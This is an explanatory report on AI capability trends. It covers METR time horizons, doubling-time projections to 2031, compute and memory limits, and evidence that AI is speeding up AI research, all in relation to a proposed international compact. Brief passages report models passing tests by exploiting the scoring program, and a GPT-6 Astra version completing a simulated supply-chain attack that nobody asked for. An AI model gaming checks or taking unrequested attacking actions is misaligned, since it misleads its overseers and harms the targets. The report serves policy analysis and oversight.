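AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Inc. Russia describes the drafts as voluntary industry standards covering monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research and risk management.

The UK government says it will pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as health and energy to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill doesn't yet cover government services like those of the Department for Work and Pensions. Ministers will propose an amendment, but it would only commit them to reviewing whether to include those services.

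Burnham wants agreement on the compact during 2027. He accepted that the world couldn't wait until the leaders' summit that November, but set no earlier deadline. If the leaders sign it at the summit and governments only then propose laws to carry it out, the duties would begin in November 2028 at California's pace with SB 53, or in July 2029 at South Korea's. At the EU's pace with general-purpose models, they would begin in February 2032, just after the five-year period in the claim ends.

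## What capability measurements show, and whether chips and power can sustain the trend

Whether duties under Burnham's compact would begin too late depends on *T*. Capability tests can be used to estimate *T* for the first of the five events called transformation, the arrival of AI that can do tasks that take a skilled person a month or a year. Most such estimates start from the time horizons that METR, a non-profit, publishes for frontier models.

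### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. METR times people on each task. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
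2. It runs an AI model on the same tasks, with software tools, six times each. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write out the equation in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. If *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, then

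ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher *β* means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer, and for a given *β*, a higher *α* means a more capable model. At a 50% success rate, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) hours. At 80%, the odds are 4, so the horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/*β*).

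Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, each doubling of a task's length cuts the model's odds of success by 44%. It would have about a 64% chance of completing an 8-hour task and a 36% chance of completing a 32-hour one. Extending the same pattern would put the 99% horizon at about four minutes, though this is only an illustration. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them accurately.

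The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time an AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks near its horizon. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, the model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

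In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account of why agents succeed less often at longer tasks. An agent might run a constant risk of a ruinous mistake for each minute the task would take a human. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* would then be 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be 32% of *h*. For Mythos that would be about five hours, but the measured figure is 3.1. The mismatch was larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on an older version of the test, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Under Ord's rule, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. These models evidently fail some fairly short tasks for reasons other than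 length.

### The rival doubling times

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's values for the main models up to February 2026.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

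*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's founding paper on the horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one by AISI, are about four months.

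The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. In the table, the horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling every 6.3 months. It then grew 18-fold in the 14 months to Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.4 months. Projections depend heavily on which estimate is used. The horizon grows 17-fold in a year if it doubles every 89 days, compared with 8-fold if it doubles every four months and about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven.

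METR published further results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new round added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. This doesn't rule out a slowdown, because growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential at first. METR says that small differences in early data lead to wildly different estimates of where that growth would level off.

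### Extending the trend to 2031

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000. Mythos's 50% horizon would have to double about 7 times to grow from 16 hours to a working year. The 80% horizon, which starts at 3.1 hours, would need 9.3 doublings. The table shows when the trend would reach each length if it continued from March 2026.

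| Doubling time | Month, 50% success | Year, 50% success | Month, 80% success | Year, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 | February 2028 | April 2029 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 | July 2029 | August 2031 |
| 12 months | August 2029 | March 2033 | December 2031 | July 2035 |

The last row is a hypothetical slowdown. To reach year-long tasks within five years of March 2026, the 50% horizon must double at least every 8.6 months and the 80% horizon at least every 6.4. Moving the deadline to the end of 2031 adds nine months and relaxes those limits to 9.9 and 7.4 months. All three measured doubling times are short enough to meet the later deadline, though at seven months the 80% horizon would meet it only four months early.

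The duties in Burnham's compact could begin in November 2028 at the earliest. On the four-month trend, AI would manage half of year-long software tasks four months before then, but wouldn't manage 80% of them until five months after. Whether *L* exceeds *T* therefore depends on how reliable AI has to be for the event to count as having happened.

*The Customer Is the Builder* makes a similar projection and calls it an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace software products. Its range of dates comes from resampling the models 10,000 times and leaves out the considerable uncertainty about METR's tasks.

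### Why the latest values are so uncertain

METR can measure a model's horizon well only if the model fails many of the test tasks. The January update raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But models were soon solving many of the long tasks too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR employee, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four reliably.

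As a result, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has stressed how noisy the estimate is. If the true value was 5 hours, the horizon doubled every 4.8 months after o1, and if it was 66 hours, it doubled every 2.1 months. Much of the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore be noise. When METR added Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The estimates could also be too low, and the METR employee guessed that the horizon on such tasks would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026.

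With so few tasks, a single type can also skew the result. *How to game the METR plot* finds only six tasks of two to four hours in the older test, most of them from hacking contests. A company that trained its model on such contests could lengthen the model's horizon without making it much better at anything else.

The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because contractors know less about a task's background than someone who does that work every day. If every time were too long by the same factor, correcting them would shorten the horizons by that factor but leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would be wrong only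 if the factor differed between short and long tasks.

Scores also depend on how METR counts cheating. Models sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR has several people review suspicious runs before it finalizes the score. If a stricter view of cheating halved the odds of success at every task length, the 50% horizon on Mythos's curve would drop from 16 hours to 7.

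### Whether twice the horizon is twice the ability

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was within that easier range. If they are right, METR's chart exaggerates the progress of 2023 and 2024 relative to what came later. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

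Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI ability has even steps, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, so nobody can say that ability itself is "improving exponentially". That is correct, but an estimate of *T* needs only the date on which AI can do a task of a stated length, and hours measure length well enough. The objection does weaken confidence that a trend line through shorter tasks will stay straight for tasks of a month or a year.

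Another critic thinks METR understates progress. People, like AIs, fail more often as tasks get longer, so a fixed 50% success threshold is a higher standard, relative to human performance, on long tasks than on short ones. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI with the human success rate at each task length, and argues that growth may be faster than exponential by this measure. The evidence is thin because METR has played down its human success rates, saying its testers had little incentive to finish long tasks.

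### Other tests of the same trend

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam notes that each doubling of the 80% horizon has corresponded to a rise of about five points. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, which suggests that the trend continued after May, when METR's older test could no longer measure it. But the two measures aren't independent, because the five-point figure comes from the models METR had already tested.

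Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on skills that are harder to check.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, new models were above that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In September, AISI reported on an early version of GPT-6 Astra that ran without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a software supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor,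 GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). That test measures what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do.

Hard benchmarks now stay hard for a year or two at most. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, had risen from 5% to 25% since January, and that the best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take mathematicians hours or days, had risen from 10% to 25%. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was about 5% in July 2025, but Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version in September 2026 (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that are all solvable by people, the best model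 scored 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% on the version that ARC Prize, which runs the test, treats as comparable.

Companies may have trained their models to do well on these tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that such gains don't always carry over to real applications. Either way, benchmarks become outdated quickly, which is a practical problem for legislators. EU laws take about 20 months on average to pass, so a law triggered by a score on today's hardest test might come into force after every leading model had passed that score.

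### What a long horizon means for real work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most paid work. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences. For example, a program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. He concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

METR itself has found evidence of a gap. In March 2026 it reported that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests. In its November results, models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

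METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at fields outside software, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and much of the data was less reliable. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of *T* fits all office work.

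#### Records from inside AI companies

The best evidence on real tasks comes from AI companies' own research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time must have more than doubled in seven months. However, OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times itself, and its researchers may have learned to give the agents more suitable work.

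Naam uses data from the same companies to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

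His results and OpenAI's are compatible, because agents can improve on long tasks that they used to fail while still making too many mistakes on short ones to reach 80%. The growth of the gap matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap would delay each date in the projection by about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate and 35 at the seven-month rate. The 80% horizon on real work, starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, would have to double every 6.7 months to reach a working month by the end of 2031, and every 4.8 months to reach a working year. So agents could do year-long real work at 80% success by then only if the faster recent trend also held for messy tasks, and Naam's data suggest that it hasn't so far.

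#### How much reliability matters

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar. How low it is depends on who is using the system. A firm can profit from an agent that fails half the time if checking the result takes minutes and doing the work takes days, but it couldn't let such an agent run its payroll. An attacker can try again after a failure. If attempts were independent, five tries at 50% would produce at least one success 97% of the time. They aren't fully independent, since GPT-5 never solved some tasks, but repetition still helps an attacker more than it helps a payroll department. The 50% horizon is therefore more relevant to rules on hacking, and the 80% horizon or higher to forecasts about jobs.

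Cost is another limit. METR compared how much agents and people must spend to get the same result on one research problem, speeding up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people spent roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models were each allowed to spend up to $10,000, and the best of them, Opus 4.8, achieved a gain of about 1.5%. Depending on the model, people got more for the money once the budget passed a point between $0 and $3,300. The comparison covers only one problem, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain, but it suggests that an agent able to do a long task may still cost more than a person.

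### How long spending can keep growing

Horizons have lengthened while companies have rapidly increased their investment in AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If so, the trend can continue only while those inputs keep growing or AI-driven research makes up for the shortfall.

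In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Its *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether electricity, chips, data or delays inside very large computer systems would stop that growth. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest limit and chips next. Epoch noted that such a run would happen only if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

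They are now spending on that scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Another five years of 77% growth would take their annual spending to about $12.5 trillion in 2031, more than a third of today's US GDP. Investors won't fund that without an enormous rise in revenue, so spending growth will almost certainly slow before 2031.

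As a rough calculation, if each dollar buys 40% more computing power every year, slowing annual spending growth from 77% to 20% would reduce the growth of total computing power from about 2.5-fold a year to 1.7-fold. If the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, the slowdown would stretch a doubling time of four months to seven, or one of seven months to twelve. Nobody has established that the relationship is proportional, and better training methods could break it. Bengio and colleagues point out that the benchmark gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs.

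### Electricity and memory chips

The world has enough electricity for AI. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that data centres' use would more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, still just under 3% of the world's consumption. Getting enough electricity to one place on time is harder, because power lines, turbines and permits can take longer than the buildings. Epoch estimated in a 2024 analysis that a single site might draw between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030. In September 2026 it listed the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, at 0.95 gigawatts, already close to the low end of that range. Companies can pay to get round a slow grid by building their own gas plants or spreading a training run over several sites.

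Memory production may be harder to expand quickly. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. New factories take years to build, and manufacturers hesitate to build them because past booms have ended in gluts. A shortage would raise prices, so each dollar would buy less computing power than the rough calculation assumes, but it wouldn't stop AI progress.

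### Ord's case for a slowdown

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) and related essays that reinforcement learning used to take up a small part of a model's training budget, so companies could increase it tenfold, and then tenfold again, at little extra cost. Once it accounts for a large share of the budget, the next tenfold increase makes the whole training run several times more expensive. If he is right, the rapid gains since 2024 are partly a one-off. Ord also thinks reinforcement learning is inefficient because each further improvement takes a very large increase in computing power.

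Epoch's work doesn't refute this. Its 2024 analysis is about how large training runs can become, whereas Ord doubts that larger runs will improve models as much as before. Its index is evidence against any slowdown before September 2026, since Astra was on or slightly above the trend, but Ord puts the start of the slowdown in 2027.

Only a quite strong version of his view would also rule out year-long tasks by the end of 2031. If the horizon on METR's tasks doubles every four months until the end of 2027 and every seven months after that, it would reach one working year at 80% success in May 2030, about a year later than with no slowdown. If it instead doubles every twelve months from the start of 2028, it would reach that length in January 2032, just after the five-year period ends.

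## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind these trends. If AI systems take over much of it, AI could improve faster than trends from earlier models imply. This possibility is the main reason to expect a sudden change, and it was central to the AI Security Institute directors' letter to Burnham.

People disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. In a note for METR, the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some writers use the term whenever AI helps improve AI, which already happens. Others reserve it for growth that keeps accelerating, or for AI that needs no human help.

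Even if AI did all the research on AI, progress might not keep speeding up, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask instead whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if a company adds no staff or computing power.

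### A model of the loop

Most work on this question adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given result, and let *R* be research effort. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

*R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

The exponent *λ* is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress. A positive *β* means ideas get harder to find as software improves.

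If AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so growth accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β*.

If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, every doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If *β* is instead 0.75, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes a year in both cases.

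| Case | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 12 months | 12 months | 32-fold |
| *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.5 | 12 months | 9.1 months | 59-fold |
| *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.75 | 12 months | 18.2 months | 18-fold |

The accelerating case is milder than the word "explosion" suggests. Over the first five years, it produces less than one more doubling than constant growth would. Mathematically, its doublings become so short that software improves without limit after about 15 years, though no real system could do this.

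An initial jump in research effort can matter more. If a company's AI systems suddenly multiplied its research effort by ten, progress would become about four times as fast, since 10^0.6 is roughly 4, and the first doubling would take three months. Even with *β* at 0.75, where the loop gradually loses strength, software would then double about 11 times in five years. The tenfold figure is only an illustration of how *T* could shrink a great deal without self-sustaining acceleration.

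### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can't observe *λ* and *β* directly, but they can estimate the ratio from the period when people did the research. If software grew at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If the ratio is above 1, the loop would accelerate.

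In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his estimate with earlier ones. Two came from the research organisation Forethought, one by Eth and Davidson and the other by Davidson and Houlden. Others were by Erdil and colleagues and by Ho and Whitfill, whose estimate Epoch AI published.

| Estimate | Type of software | Central ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
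| Eth and Davidson | Several types | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Both worked cases, with ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, therefore fall within the published range. Only Ho and Whitfill's result for language models is entirely above 1. Chess programs may tell us little about language models.

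Tadepalli also thinks the standard model is incomplete, because it assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one, and so that enough copies of a weak AI could do what a strong one does. In his version, AI must improve in two ways at once. It must become able to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to people will delay the rest. It must also do each task with less computing power, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread more and more thinly over the newly automated work.

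Tadepalli finds that AI is probably gaining new tasks quickly enough, with a central ratio of 3.45, while efficiency is on the borderline at 1.07. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than knowing everything else combined.

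He estimates that every doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This estimate is uncertain because he bases it on the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite. METR chose those tasks to test AI models, and real research may contain many more long ones.

### Whether experiments would hold AI back

AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use scarce chips. If a project takes ten weeks of thinking and coding and ten weeks of waiting for results, an AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would only halve the total time. It could save more time if more careful thought allowed it to run fewer or smaller experiments, so the dispute is largely about how far thinking can replace experiments.

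Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether a shortage of computing power would stop AI from speeding up its own development. They got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, extra thinking can largely replace computing power, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the process. Their other model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and in it extra thinking is almost useless without more computing power. They had limited data on computing power and wages, and their results don't settle which model is right.

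Companies' spending shows that experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. They also cite evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. If that evidence is right, some of the gains credited to researchers depended on ever-larger runs, and software might improve more slowly once the runs stop growing.

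AI may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to check and then runs into the parts it can't improve. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI research can at most double its speed. Data and politics could also be limits. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

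Money could have the opposite effect. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these help produce better models. This loop is slower because companies have to build things, but it could relieve some of the shortages.

### What the companies report

AI companies have reported steep increases in 2026 in how much of their work AI does. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Fortune noted that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

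An eightfold increase in code produces a smaller increase in research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate its size. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, a common economic model in which coding and other work can partly replace each other implies that eight times the code multiplies a researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But if every project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects, and much of the extra code would be wasted.

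Kwa concludes that researchers' output has plausibly more than doubled, but others at METR disagree. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and his formula gives exactly a doubling of output.

Anthropic has also tried to measure directly how much of its research AI does. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Staff had divided the work into 378 types of task, weighted by the time people spent on each, and the company used its own models to rate how far AI had automated them. Tadepalli points out that it published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

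OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, and according to Help Net Security, over half of the tasks of four to eight hours that the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

Spending is harder to inflate than a claim about ability. Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would come to about $150,000 a year per researcher. OpenAI evidently expects the agents to be worth a lot, though the chart doesn't show what the spending achieved.

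Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and earlier work had shown that people answer such questions poorly.

### Trials and independent case studies

In an earlier controlled trial, in early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to do tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Their own estimates of how much AI helped them were unreliable.

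METR repeated the trial with later tools and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, so neither result alone shows that AI helped.

The true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to save them a lot of time. Many also run several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task is hard to interpret. METR's progress report therefore calls the method unreliable. This means the best design for measuring cause and effect has stopped working just as the effect may have become large. The trials also tested programming on open-source projects, not AI research.

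In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. For each question, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

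Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. The agents also ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, which is weaker than the models Anthropic now has in-house. Even so, the result fits the companies' reports better than it may seem to. If much of the work in AI research is engineering, agents can speed it up a good deal while people still supply the ideas. It is unclear how long people can do so before they become the bottleneck.

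### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

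METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic hasn't put the brakes on AI") reports. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes the unreleased models, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

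METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, AI would be adding about 80% to the old rate of progress, and everything else about 20%. Researchers mostly use Claude as an assistant. Claude could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

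METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident in this finding.

#### How solid the doubling is

Ord has made the best-known objection, which Rodriguez sets out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Mythos, one of the models behind the rise, came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord estimates an acceleration of about 1.4 times. Benjamin Todd had made a similar point in May in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noting that Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger.

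Lorica reports that METR's own estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks. Anthropic may have been partly catching up with its rivals. The steady rise of Epoch AI's index since 2024 and Naam's analysis of OpenAI's records are also evidence against an industry-wide doubling. The evidence for a doubling therefore comes from one company, and partly from models nobody else can test.

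METR's defenders reply that benchmark scores were not its main evidence. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the scores are the only part of the analysis that Anthropic didn't redact. Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and said he ended up convinced. The scores could also miss some progress. The progress of Anthropic's models on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

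The redactions are the larger difficulty. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He may be right, but the redactions leave legislators with a conclusion they can't verify.

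The acceleration would have been hard to notice from outside the AI companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included, and METR saw those because Anthropic gave it access.

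### A threshold that nobody can measure precisely

Anthropic has said that by the time it reaches a threshold of two years' progress in one, it will have taken steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely. Its August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". A few weeks later Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The two statements are compatible, because AI can speed up research without doubling its pace.

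But the August figure was closer to the threshold than it sounds, because METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, judging partly by what it expects of its next models, and that it is still considering the implications.

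A threshold like this would be hard to use in a law. If the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, a regulator couldn't prove that a company had passed 2. The regulator would also need data that only the company holds. Anthropic's answer changed within a few months, and even the fastest of the AI laws passed since 2021 took four months from draft to application.

### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

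Progress can double in speed and then settle at the new pace. To find out whether it would go on accelerating, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

1. How much better software gets when research effort rises. They estimate a ratio of 1.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. They have almost no direct evidence on this.
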